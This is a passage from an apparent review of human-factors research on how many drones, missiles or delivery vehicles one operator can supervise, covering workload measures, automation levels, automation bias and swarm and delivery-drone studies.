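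The missiles needed no steering and sent no video. The operator's work came in bursts, choosing a missile under the rules of engagement whenever a new target appeared. Operators controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. According to the full results, published in 2007, situation awareness and performance on three separate measures fell significantly when operators tried to control 16. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline with 17 aircraft compared with 10 or 11.

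The 2007 results also supported the 70% utilization threshold, which predicted a significant drop in performance. The researchers suggested that the threshold might help set staffing levels for other unmanned vehicles. The idea is attractive to anyone who wants a limit, because the same percentage of busy time could apply to two demanding drones or a dozen easy ones.

During the other 30% of the time, a missile controller isn't redirecting anything but still has to watch the map and keep the plan in mind. For an operator who has to study live video between commands, 70% might be far too high.

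The experiments so far compare as follows:

| Experiment | Vehicles | What the operator did for each | Where decline began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | 1 or 2 drones | Steered it or typed in its destination, searched its video, watched its gauges | At 2 for the search and most gauge readings; no decline in the main task |
| Durga | 1 or 2 drones | Monitored it | At 2 |
| McGuire and Monarrez | Up to 4 drones | Launched it and dealt with its emergencies | Above 1 |
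| Carretta and colleagues | 1, 2 or 4 videos | Searched the video for targets | More false alarms with more videos; no fall in hits |
| Dutch student pairs | 1 to 4 drones for two people | Supervised its route and instruments; a partner ran its camera | No decline in performance up to 4 |
| Nelson and colleagues | 3 or 5 drones | Accepted or rejected new routes, checked its images | At 5 for response times and the warning light; no decline in marking tanks |
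| Shillig and colleagues | 2 to 7 drones | Assigned tasks and kept track of its position | No significant decline |
| Cummings and the 2007 results | 8, 12 or 16 missiles | Redirected it when targets changed | At 16 |

The last column has to be read with the second, because Nelson and colleagues, for example, could not have found a decline at four drones when they didn't test four. The general order still makes sense, since people struggled with two drones when each needed steering and a constant search, but coped with eight or more missiles that needed only an occasional decision.

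### How operators fall behind

The ScanEagle operators said they found it hard to avoid tunnel vision during an emergency. This fits the mistakes they made while working on one aircraft, when they missed faults on others or let them enter uncleared airspace.

Operators with tunnel vision can fixate on a less urgent problem. In the missile experiment, questions arrived through the chat window, and the instructors repeatedly told people to answer them only when nothing else needed attention. Many still answered every question before redirecting a missile. Cummings classified people as "chatty" if they were still answering ten seconds after an order to redirect a missile, and found that these people scored worse overall. The correlation was about −0.29, so chattiness accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Cummings had not planned this analysis and treated it as exploratory.

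Pilots may narrow their attention partly by choice. In an earlier experiment with the Illinois simulator, pilots who had zoomed in on a target tended to miss system failures even when an alarm sounded. In a later experiment, Wickens and colleagues offered $10 and $5 prizes to the best two pilots in each group of six. The pilots with audible alarms noticed nearly all the failures, including those during close inspections. The researchers inferred that the pilots in the earlier experiment could have responded but had not made the effort. The two experiments used different people, and the prizes may not explain the whole difference.

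Switching between drones also takes time. When events on the two Illinois drones overlapped, the joystick group usually needed longer to handle both than the two tasks would have taken one after the other. If a report took 20 seconds and a gauge took 10, for example, doing both could take more than 30, because the pilots went back and forth and had to recall where they had left off each time. This delay was much shorter with the autopilot or with audible alarms.

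Eye tracking at the German military university showed how pilots resumed work with a drone. When a pilot knew where the drone was, their eyes jumped to it almost at once. A less certain pilot often looked first at a different drone, particularly one they had just given an order, and then at the right one. With still less awareness, the pilot's eyes wandered around the map. One such search took only half a second. Confusing two drones and giving the wrong one an order is more serious, but Shillig and colleagues did not test how often that happens.

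### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

A common theory of workload predicts that performance stays level as work increases, as long as people have more capacity than the task requires. Once the task requires more capacity than they have, performance falls and keeps falling as work increases.

In most of these experiments, performance seems to have declined gradually as vehicles were added. The cadets slowed by a few seconds, and the Illinois pilots missed more bunkers but still reached their buildings. The Reaper pilots at NASA Ames left their drones circling for longer but kept finishing tasks. None of the experiments found a number of vehicles at which routine supervision stopped working altogether.

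These experiments are not well suited to finding a sudden drop in performance. Testing two vehicle counts can't distinguish a sudden drop from a steady decline, and even three counts leave a lot of room. Performance that was worse with 16 missiles than with 12 might have declined steadily from 12 onwards or dropped sharply at 15. Averages also hide sudden failures, because the mean falls gently if one person in ten loses control completely and the others do slightly worse.

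The cadets had ten seconds to respond to the warning light, so a two-second delay would turn a nine-second response into a miss. This may be why their score on the light dropped by 20 percentage points while their other responses slowed by only two or three seconds. Drone operators also face deadlines, such as when they must change a drone's course before a collision or send a veto before a weapon fires.

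Queueing theory offers another reason to expect a curve that steepens. In a simple textbook model, requests for help arrive at random and one operator deals with them in turn. If the average job takes *S* seconds and utilization is *ρ*, the average wait is

$$\text{wait} = S \cdot \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With 20-second jobs, a vehicle waits 20 seconds on average when the operator is busy half the time. The average wait rises to 47 seconds at 70%, 80 seconds at 80% and three minutes at 90%. Waits in a real fleet would be somewhat less extreme, because a drone that is already waiting doesn't usually send a second request. In this model, waits are already growing quickly by 70% but don't jump there, so a threshold of 65% or 75% would be about as easy to defend.

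Performance came closest to collapsing in the ScanEagle experiment, because it made several aircraft fail at the same time. A limit based on average workload would not account for simultaneous failures.

### Ratings, awareness and task scores

In these experiments, workload ratings, situation awareness and task scores often don't worsen at the same point, so it matters which of them a limit uses. Nelson and colleagues asked the cadets to rate themselves after each run. With five drones instead of three, average workload rose from 4.2 to 7.0 and perceived situation awareness fell from 5.7 to 4.5. The cadets also thought they had performed worse, although they had identified the same share of tanks.

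The Dutch student pairs showed a smaller version of this, as one partner's workload rating rose and nothing else changed. People who watched four videos were less confident in their decisions than people who watched one, although they found as many targets. Ratings seem to change before performance does, which could make them a useful early warning. But the participants could see how many drones they had, and someone who has just received two more may rate the work as harder partly because they expect it to be.

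Pupil size avoids that problem to some extent, since people can't easily adjust it to fit their opinion. The ScanEagle operators' pupils widened when they handled more than one aircraft, which McGuire and Monarrez took as a sign of greater mental effort. In that experiment, at least, pupil size and mistakes both suggested a heavier workload.

Situation awareness gave the least consistent results. Cummings scored the missile controllers' answers in the chat window and found no significant difference in awareness between workload levels. In the 2007 results, awareness was significantly worse with 16 missiles. The two findings may rest on different comparisons. Cummings suspected that the questions were not sensitive enough, or that the chat window had made some people lose track of the missiles. Either problem would make awareness scores a weak basis for a limit.

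### Who took part, and for how long

Several of the experiments tested students or cadets. Professionals might manage more drones because routine actions take them less effort. The ScanEagle operators had relevant experience and did badly, but they also had the hardest task, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether experience helps.

The groups were also small, and with five pilots or eight pairs of students, only a large difference will reach statistical significance. So the Dutch experiment doesn't establish that four aircraft are as easy as one, and Shillig and colleagues can't rule out a real loss of awareness at three drones. The Illinois and Navy results are stronger because more people took part and the differences were clear.

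The cadets worked for eight minutes at a time and the Dutch students for about fifteen, including the questionnaires. The Illinois missions had ten legs of roughly five to eight minutes each. Army drones of that period could stay in the air for about 18 hours. Wickens and colleagues note that people watching for rare targets commonly get worse at detecting them within the first half hour, so the shortest experiments ended before this decline was likely.

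Operators in a simulator can't crash a real aircraft or kill the wrong person. Real danger might make them concentrate harder, as the small prizes seem to have done in Illinois, or fix their attention on one drone. Calm conditions probably make the estimated limits too high. The cadets worked in a quiet room, and none of their drones broke down. Nelson and colleagues suspected that a fire or a missile hit would change the results enough to justify only two or three drones per supervisor.

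## How automation changes the limit

Much of the gap between the two drones in Illinois and the Navy's twelve missiles comes from differences in automation, so a limit on vehicles per operator makes sense only for a particular level of automation. But automation also changes how operators spend the time it frees and can create new ways for them to fall behind.

### Where the extra capacity comes from

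Someone flying a drone by joystick who can ignore it for at most five seconds, and needs 20 seconds for each correction, has no time for a second drone. An autopilot that holds the drone level and follows a route takes over the two inner control loops, flight and navigation. The drone can then fly unattended until it arrives or meets something unexpected. This might raise its neglect time to the 100 seconds of the earlier example and its fan-out to six. Cummings and Mitchell argue in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that the innermost loop must be fully automatic before one person can supervise several drones.

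Shorter interactions can raise fan-out further. Suppose the operator spends 4 of the 20 seconds noticing which drone needs help, 6 remembering what it was doing, 7 working out a plan and 3 entering it. If software proposes a plan and carries it out at one click, planning and entry might take a second each. The interaction then lasts 12 seconds, and fan-out rises to about nine.

That calculation assumes that the operator spends only one second checking the plan. If the check takes six seconds, the interaction lasts 17 seconds and fan-out is just under seven. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore came from the shorter check. A one-second check may be acceptable for a survey flight, but checking the plan is a large part of the reason for having an operator for an armed drone.

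Group commands go further still, because one order then serves many vehicles.

### What better displays achieved

Porat and colleagues measured how much improved displays helped five experienced operators monitor the health of simulated drones. At first, the screen showed one drone at a time, and the operators checked 13 readings for each drone against a paper checklist. Checking a drone took five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. With five drones, the operators were exhausted within an hour and could not imagine handling a sixth.

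The researchers then showed all the drones on the screen at once and marked each reading as normal, close to its limit or faulty. A check now took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. Doubling the fleet to ten drones did not change these times. A later version showed each drone as a single icon on the map and alerted operators when one strayed off course. It cut the time to notice a deviation from three minutes to five seconds. With this version, operators managed the 15 to 17 drones reported earlier.

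The researchers next improved the display by adding graphs of how each reading had changed. Operators could then find the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95% of cases, but they managed fewer drones, at most ten, because they spent more of their time diagnosing faults. A regulator who compared the two displays only by the number of drones per operator would prefer the one that made faults harder to diagnose.

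The same five people tried every version, with at least a month between them, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Better tools helped less when operators also had to use the cameras. In another of the team's experiments, ten operators tracked a vehicle through a city with either one drone or a pair in which software positioned one drone relative to the other. They kept the vehicle locked in view 42% of the time with the pair and 31% with the single drone. When they had three drones and several separate tasks, seven of the ten quit before the scenarios ended.

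The researchers then built tools that let an operator steer a drone by pointing its camera or have it revisit a list of places automatically. With two drones, the tools cut the time an operator needed to settle into the task from six minutes to two. The tools made little difference to how many vehicles the operator missed.

### Consent and exception

Under management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time, so the action goes ahead if the operator does nothing. The two are adjacent levels on Sheridan and Verplank's widely used ten-level scale of automation.

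| | Manual control | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works out the action | The operator | The software | The software |
| If the operator does nothing | No action | No action | The software acts |
| Time available for judgement | Until the opportunity passes, minus the time spent preparing the action | Until the opportunity passes | Until the veto period ends |

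Suppose four drones each propose an attack at the same moment, and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge each one. With a 30-second veto period, the operator can judge one attack properly and spend ten seconds on another. The other two go ahead without review. Under management by consent, reviewing all four takes 80 seconds, and some targets may escape in that time, but no weapon fires until the operator has approved the attack.

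Requiring an operator to approve each engagement doesn't guarantee careful judgement, since an operator with a long queue can click through the requests without assessing them. But under management by exception, where the system acts unless the operator vetoes it, the number of engagements can keep rising after the operator has run out of time to judge them.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared all three arrangements in a study where people supervised one, two or four simulated drones and looked for targets. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) summarizes the results. Management by consent gave the best performance and situation awareness, although workload ratings were not always better. Under manual control, performance declined sharply as the number of drones increased.

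In a 2004 experiment with two and four drones, Ruff and other colleagues found no significant difference between management by consent and management by exception. Supervising four drones was harder than supervising two. But people assigned to management by exception usually carried out the proposed action themselves before the software could. This effectively turned it into management by consent, so we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when operators let the software act.

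The researchers then kept the fleet at four drones and varied the veto period. Shorter periods raised workload and lowered performance. A veto period of only a few seconds may therefore add time pressure without giving the operator much control over the outcome.

### An aid that predicted overload

In an experiment at MIT, Mitchell and colleagues had each operator supervise four drones in an easier and a harder session. They compared several kinds of support, which differed in the help operators received with scheduling and firing. The revised fan-out formula later used waiting times from this experiment.

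The simplest version listed targets and deadlines in a table. The "passive" version showed the same information as color-coded timelines. The "active" version kept those timelines, highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested moving a deadline. The "super active" version also had timelines but used management by exception, so the computer would arm and fire unless the operator stopped it, with up to 30 seconds to do so.

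Operators performed about equally well with all four versions in the easier session. In the harder one, the active group had the lowest scores, the longest waiting times and the lowest ratings for situation awareness, although the researchers had expected the active version to do well.

Much of the trouble came from a button that operators could use to request a later deadline for an attack. The simulator approved each request with a probability of

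$$P = 1 - e^{-t/450}$$

where *t* is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request had an 86% chance of success 15 minutes ahead, 49% five minutes ahead and 12% with one minute left. Participants didn't know the formula, only that early requests had a better chance. Each reply took five seconds, and they could ask as often as they liked.

The highlights drew the active group's attention to bottlenecks up to 15 minutes away, and participants tried to fix the whole schedule. This was difficult because moving one deadline usually affected the drone's later targets. The software's suggestions could also solve one conflict and create another. Participants knew that distant predictions were less reliable than near ones, but under pressure they treated both as equally likely. In the harder session, they averaged about 27 requests each, compared with 5 in the group with the plain table.

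Operators neglected the drones while they rearranged the schedule. Those in both the active and passive groups focused on the timeline and often flew drones through danger zones that were visible on the map. Some tried to fire when the timeline showed that an attack was due, then found that the drone was circling at the wrong target.

Mitchell and colleagues also blame poor judgement of the odds, because operators kept requesting a delay until the last moment. But by the formula, an operator who asked every five seconds during the final minute would have about a 58% chance of at least one approval, if the requests were independent. The larger problem was that three other drones flew unsupervised while the operator spent that minute on one target.

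The passive group had the same timelines without the highlights and did not fall behind in the same way, which suggests that the predictions caused the problem. But each version had only three operators, so one or two weak ones could have had a large effect on the results. The overall difference in scores between the versions was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). The two accounts of the experiment also differ. In the 2005 report, the active group did significantly worse than only the management-by-exception group, while in the 2006 paper it did worse than all three other groups.

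The researchers compare this setup to management by consent, but it was not a clean test of that, because the operator had to request the change the software suggested and the request could fail. The result is better evidence against adding predictions to a display without testing them under heavy workload. A manufacturer could easily present an overload warning as a reason to allow more drones per operator, even though the warning might reduce the number an operator can supervise.

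The experiment also shows how people respond to overload. One operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep all four going, left one circling for almost five minutes and missed six targets. His control of the others improved after he gave up on the neglected drone. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a supervisor needs a safe way to stop supervising a drone, such as sending it home or handing it to a colleague.

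### Over-trust and missed failures

Management by exception gave the highest average scores in the MIT experiment, but an average can hide the most serious mistakes. Commanders sometimes removed a target from the list and announced the change with a red message and a sound. The operator then had to make sure no drone attacked it. Participants attacked removed targets eight times, seven of them in the harder session.

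The manual group and the group using management by exception made more of these mistakes than the other two groups, but there were only eight mistakes in total, so the difference could easily be chance. Cummings and Mitchell interpret the errors under management by exception as possible automation bias, relying on a computer's choice without looking for evidence against it. They conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even if it improves overall performance, and may suit reconnaissance better.

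Other observations make the operators look less careless. In the 13 cases where people using management by exception correctly stopped an attack, they used the veto box only five times. In the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps and suggested that they understood what had changed. Operators could deal well with a change they noticed, but if they missed one, the computer would fire anyway.

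The researchers also rated this group as the most aware of the current situation, although no better at predicting what would happen next. The awareness rating is hard to interpret because it partly depended on how long drones waited unnecessarily at targets. The computer shortened those waits by firing on time, which could have raised the group's rating even if the operators were no more aware. The 2006 paper says the awareness scores came from questions in the chat window, but the 2005 report says the researchers abandoned those scores and used observers' ratings.

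Automatic firing also freed less attention than one might expect. The group using management by exception answered chat messages about as slowly as the manual group. Mitchell and colleagues suspected this group had to work harder to keep track of what the computer was doing.

During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators didn't recognize that the system had locked onto aircraft instead of enemy missiles. They were not supervising a fleet of drones, so keeping the number of vehicles per person low is not enough to prevent this kind of error.

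Too little automation can also cause accidents. Mitchell and colleagues attribute a 1999 Predator crash in Bosnia to the extra work that ice on the aircraft created for its operators, and argue that automatic flight control could have prevented it.

It is hard to catch a computer's mistake without knowing why it chose a plan. In a 2004 study described by Mitchell and colleagues, Roth and colleagues found that people could understand the plans software made for teams of drones but not the reasons behind them, so they could not judge how good the plans were or predict the effect of changing them. Explanations might help, but other drones have to wait while the operator reads them. The active group's experience is a reason to test whether an explanation improves decisions enough to justify the time it takes.

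There is less evidence about lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues list fading manual and mental skills among the risks of high automation, but their participants had at most two hours of training before two half-hour sessions, which is too little time to lose a skill. Over months or years, operators who rarely take control may well get worse at it, which would matter most in an emergency. Testing this would require following operators for much longer.

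### Help that changes with the workload

A fixed level of automation can be too much at one moment and too little at the next, so some researchers have tried changing it during the mission. Wilson and Russell used body signals to detect when an operator was under heavy load, and their system then slowed the drone. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this helped operators hit more targets and miss fewer weapon-release points.

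Slowing a drone lengthens its neglect time, but Mitchell and colleagues object that a drone can't slow down if it has to reach a target at a fixed time. They also note that the level of automation itself never changed. According to Porat and colleagues, Wilson and Russell's results suggest that such help works better when the system adjusts to the individual operator instead of to group averages. A legal limit based on an average operator would also fail to account for individual differences.

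Other experiments that Porat and colleagues review indicate that automation has to fit the way people work. Calhoun and colleagues had operators assign camera tasks to drones and then choose the drones' routes. Operators performed better when both steps had the same level of automation. Cummings and colleagues varied how often automated planners revised their plans, and found that frequent revisions raised operators' workload and worsened overall performance.

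Hocraffer and Nam reached a more encouraging conclusion in their 2017 review of 27 papers on drone-swarm interfaces. According to Ernst et al., they found that increasing a swarm's automation and customizing its interface for the user and mission seemed to improve workload and situation awareness. This is compatible with the MIT results, because these changes can help on average even if a particular feature does harm in one system.

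### When there is too little to do

Real shifts are much longer than these experiments and can be very quiet. MIT News reports that operators of the Predator, an armed surveillance drone, work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time watching and waiting. They might watch a single house until someone enters or leaves, and they are rarely ordered to fire.

Sharing the work among more people can add to the boredom. When Porat and colleagues put two operators in charge of two drones, the operators found the mission so calm that it was boring. One person who handled both drones found the mission challenging but not overwhelming.

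Short experiments are unlikely to detect problems caused by operators having too little to do. Mitchell and colleagues predicted that management by exception would reduce situation awareness for this reason. It didn't, and they concluded that all participants had been under a substantial workload. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, which left them little opportunity to get bored.

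Mastracchio (2013), working with Cummings and others, had participants supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours, during which they had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time and became less able to stay focused as the session went on. But their reactions generally got faster, perhaps through practice. Distraction therefore doesn't prove that someone will fail to respond to an alert, though alerts can only help with problems that the software detects.

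*Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, by Christin Hart at the same university, examines how operators cope with long, quiet missions to search for, track and destroy targets. (She is not the Hart who helped develop the NASA workload questionnaire.) Less vigilant operators performed worse, but distraction did not necessarily harm performance if people managed it well. This counts against a rule requiring unbroken concentration, which few people could sustain for 12 hours.

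A rule for drone supervision should guard against too little work as well as too much, but not by setting a minimum number of drones. Extra drones might slightly relieve an operator's boredom during quiet hours, but they would also add to the workload when a radio link failed. It makes more sense to limit the length of a watch, provide relief operators and periodically check that the person on duty still responds.

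An operator can be bored for three hours and then overloaded for two minutes while supervising the same number of drones. A workload limit has to apply to those two minutes, and the rules for the quiet hours have to keep the operator attentive until the busy period begins.

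## Evidence from one person supervising dozens or a hundred vehicles

Two studies led by Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, put one person in charge of far more vehicles than the sixteen missiles at which Navy operators' performance fell. The first took place during a military exercise with ground robots and small drones. The second used a simulator belonging to Wing, a drone delivery company. Operators did not stay overloaded for long in either study, but each vehicle required much less work from them than in most of the earlier experiments.

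### A hundred robots in a mock town

The exercise was part of OFFSET, a program run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. One team designed its system to let one person direct up to 250 air and ground vehicles in a city. The final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. The team had hoped to bring 250 vehicles but brought 183, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). These were 44 ground robots and 139 small drones, none of which cost more than about $3,900. The team also used virtual vehicles, which appeared on the commander's map beside the real ones and took the same commands.

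The commander stood in a room with no direct view of the swarm. A virtual-reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn and enlarge with hand controllers. Pointing at a vehicle showed its battery level, radio link and current task. Panels to the left and right listed the commands in progress and the known hazards.

A single command could occupy several vehicles. To inspect a building, for example, the software sent four drones to look at the walls and a fifth to look at the roof.

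Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project for four years and used the interface three to eight hours a week. Their results are evidence of what experts can do with a system they know very well.

The figure of a hundred vehicles is a total over time. On 16 November, when DARPA had invited visitors, the commander had 91 real vehicles ready and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. After 30 virtual vehicles joined, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. Fewer were active at any one moment because drones kept returning for fresh batteries and simulated enemies kept knocking vehicles out.

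Adams and colleagues report that on the following day one commander had more than 100 vehicles on task at once, but these were virtual vehicles, which could not block one another and always carried out their orders. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* puts the number at up to 250 at once, which can only be right if it includes virtual vehicles.

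### From heartbeat to workload score

The researchers estimated the commanders' workload with software that Adams's group had developed in the laboratory. It took thirty seconds of sensor readings at a time and calculated each measure's average, how much it varied and whether it was rising or falling. Separate neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, used these figures to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. The mental estimate drew on heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats and changes in background noise.

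The software then added the parts together. Where a sensor was missing, the researchers filled the gap with an average value from a computer model of a similar job, and they scaled the total to run from 0 to 100:

$$\text{workload} = 100 \times \frac{\text{measured parts} + \text{average values for missing parts}}{70.4}$$

The model's highest total was 70.4. If the measured parts came to 24 and the missing parts to 10, the score would be 48. The researchers classed scores of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

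Visual workload was always one of the missing parts, so a commander frantically searching the map got the same visual score as one waiting for a battery change. One of the two commanders thought vision contributed more to workload than anything else, so the software could easily have missed some overload.

It could also have raised false alarms, because it partly counted the effects of stress as physical effort. At the start of the visitors' shift, it put one commander's physical workload at 61, while the commander's own rating was 18. The researchers agree that the commander was not moving enough to justify such high scores.

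The neural networks had been trained on data from the closest match available, a laboratory task in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. Adams and colleagues present good evidence that the score rose when the commanders had more to do. They didn't test whether a swarm commander begins to fail at a score of 60, so that threshold can't be treated as the "redline" that Hart found missing in 2006.

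### Frequent overload that added up to half an hour

The paper's abstract says that the commanders' estimated workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Yet the results class only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, which the paper gives as 3.2%. (The correct share is 3.1%. The paper seems to have divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.)

Both descriptions can be true because the score reached overload in eight of the twelve shifts, but usually briefly. At one estimate every five seconds, the 377 overload estimates add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Adams told Oregon State University that the crossings lasted "just for a few minutes at a time", and the longest unbroken one lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

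Some periods were more intense than the average. During the first 35 minutes of the visitors' shift, 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range. Many drones were blocking each other's paths over the launch area. The commander would normally have waited for the drones to resolve this on their own but, with an audience watching, issued new commands early.

The longest stretch of overload came the next day, when the radio network kept failing, and was not caused by large numbers of vehicles. Up to that point the commander had launched only two real drones. The commander tried to issue commands that did not go through while the team restarted the system with 30 virtual vehicles.

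In fact, workload had little to do with the size of the swarm:

| Shift | Real vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Average estimated workload | Share of estimates in overload | Commander's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 51.9 | 9.5% | 22.1 |
| 13 November | 74 | 20 | 44.4 | 2.2% | 35.2 |
| 16 November (visitors) | 91 | 30 | 50.5 | 7.7% | 43.9 |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 41.7 | 0% | 27.4 |
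| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 48.4 | 2.3% | 28.7 |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two commanders) | 140 | 50 | 42.2 | 0% | 37.5 |

The shift with the highest average workload estimate and the largest share of overload involved 26 virtual vehicles, which the team ran from a hotel conference room because it was raining. The commander gave that shift the lowest workload rating of all twelve. No speech was recorded that day, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the average estimates and average ratings are almost unrelated across the twelve shifts (correlation about −0.1).

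The ratings could be wrong because people who built a system may not like to admit that it is hard to use, and the estimates could be wrong for the reasons already given. A rule based on the ratings would have stopped different shifts than one based on the estimates, so adopting either would be premature until researchers know which measure to trust.

### Success, and how often the commanders stepped in

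Adams and colleagues conclude that the commanders completed their missions, but they give no mission score, such as the share of targets found, and they didn't run the same mission with a smaller swarm. On the visitors' day, the aim was to set out every working vehicle and keep as many as possible moving for half an hour, and by that measure the shift went well. The shift with the network failures is harder to call a success. The real drones finally launched in strong winds, but some began falling out of the sky, and the commander had to recall every drone of that model.

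The paper doesn't give a total for how often the commanders intervened. It charts three shifts minute by minute, and the visitors' shift gives some idea of the peaks. The mission plan started with eight commands, and twenty minutes later the commander issued fourteen more in about a minute. Some interventions were small, such as a "nudge" that made a blocked drone climb before it looked for a new route. Without totals or durations, readers can't calculate the interaction time per vehicle or compare the exercise with the fan-out formula.

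Some of the work came from crowding, which increases with the size of the swarm. The vehicles' satellite positioning could be off by five meters, and DARPA had deliberately kept the launch area small. Blocked drones had to hover while they replanned, which drained their batteries. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which adding robots to a group first raised its total output and eventually lowered it. Lack of space might therefore limit the size of a swarm before the commander's attention does.

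The hardest moments came when commanders had to choose vehicles one by one. One reported feeling "red lined" when the automatic selection could not be trusted. On one shift, it would assign real drones along with virtual ones, and a mistake could have endangered the safety crew in the launch area. Another time, the map lagged at least half a minute behind the vehicles' real positions while the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says the commanders told her they had never felt unable to continue, but the comments in the paper are less reassuring.

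The need to attend to drones individually may also explain why Xu and colleagues found a much lower comfortable limit, five to ten drones, with a similar three-dimensional map. Their pilots had to launch drones after charging, reroute them and sometimes fly them by hand.

The commander also shared decisions with another team member, who chose which plan to run and which buildings to inspect, and passed this on by voice. Both commanders said talking to other people added to their workload. The interface described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* serves three roles: a commander who follows the situation, an operator who issues the orders and a "health engineer" who diagnoses faulty vehicles.

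On the last shift, the two commanders split the town between them. One said this lowered the workload, which was consistent with the sensor data. The other found it harder because of the extra talking and the need to work out who had caused what near the boundary, but nobody collected sensor data from the second commander.

### Seventy-six delivery drones

Wing's delivery drones fly themselves, so the pilot mainly watches the airspace and the weather. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this job gets harder as the number of drones rises. Six Wing pilots each worked two one-hour sessions in the company's simulator, which covered an area around Dallas and Fort Worth.

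In the first session, the pilots each supervised about 25 to 30 airborne drones from either 10 or 24 launch sites. In the second, all six pilots had 24 sites and supervised an average of 76 drones. The researchers had wanted 80 to 100, but the average fell from 90 in the first week of testing to 62 in the second week, and they couldn't find out why.

Each session had six ten-minute parts, three of them routine. In another part, one crewed aircraft came near the delivery area, and in another, two did. The pilots had to monitor these aircraft and decide whether to pause deliveries, although the researchers designed the encounters so that no pause was necessary. In the final part, the weather report changed to high winds or low cloud, and the pilots were supposed to pause the whole operation. After a pause, no more drones took off, and those already in the air finished their deliveries.

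The researchers used a newer version of the workload software and added an eye tracker and armbands that measured muscle activity. They also used a computer model to predict the workload in advance.

| | 10 sites, few drones | 24 sites, few drones | 24 sites, many drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Predicted workload | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |
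| Measured workload | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own rating | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct awareness answers | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The model predicted overload in every condition, even during the routine parts. The measured averages were about half the overload threshold of 60 and never approached it. The pilots' ratings support the measurements, averaging 18.4 in the busier session on a scale where the lowest possible score is about 14. More drones produced a reliable but very small increase in workload towards the end of the part with two crewed aircraft.

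If anything, the pilots had too little to do. Researchers in the earlier swarm exercise classed scores of 25 or less as underload, while the cutoff in the Wing study was 20. By the swarm exercise's cutoff, the pilots with few drones and 24 sites were underloaded on average during their last routine part.

### The weather updates that pilots missed

The weather change was the only event in the hour that required pilots to pause deliveries. In the first session, four of the six had not paused when the researchers questioned them more than two minutes after the weather update. More than five minutes after it, three still hadn't paused. At least one pilot was late again in the second session.

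The number of drones probably didn't cause these misses, since most happened when the pilots had fewer drones. The weather report was a block of text in the corner of a screen, and apparently nothing alerted the pilots when it changed. Most of the pilots had been told roughly when to expect an update, but the update was easy to overlook. The researchers think the pilots did better in the second session because they had learned what to look for.

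These misses are still hard to reconcile with the report's conclusion that none of the conditions harmed performance. Every pilot who missed the update would have met a limit on workload alone.

The high awareness scores are weaker evidence than they look. Pilots answered three questions in each part of the session. The first was which crewed aircraft was behaving most erratically, and in four of the six parts the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display. The other two were whether the pilot expected to change the system's status and whether the pilot expected its operation to change soon, and the right answer was almost always no. A pilot who named any aircraft on the display and answered no to the other questions would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions right, or 78%. None of the questions was about an individual drone, so the scores don't show whether the pilots had lost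 track of any.

### Why predicted workload grows so slowly

The standard version of the computer model adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. Adams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for drones that fly themselves, and replaced it with

$$w = a(1 + r \ln n)$$

where *w* is the workload of monitoring, *a* is the workload with one drone, *n* is the number of drones and *r* controls how fast workload grows. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time *n* doubles. The idea is that people can scan a display with twice as many objects without doing twice as much work.

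The researchers set *r* at 0.5. The formula then gives a workload of *a* × (1 + 0.5 × 3.22), or 2.61*a*, for 25 drones and *a* × (1 + 0.5 × 4.38), or 3.19*a*, for 80, an increase of about 22%. In a linear model, the predicted workload would more than triple, from 25*a* to 80*a*.

The formula predicts an increase of about 18% for the numbers of drones the pilots actually had, and the full model predicts the same percentage increase, but the measured workload hardly rose. The study is strong evidence against the linear model for this job. It doesn't confirm the logarithmic model, because the researchers took *r* from earlier projects, including the swarm exercise, and two fleet sizes are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

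A curve this flat is also a poor basis for a legal limit. If a regulator set the maximum workload score at 60 and monitoring one drone scored 20, the formula would allow 54 drones. If monitoring one drone scored 10, it would allow about 22,000, so a modest error in measuring *a* would decide whether the rule had any effect.

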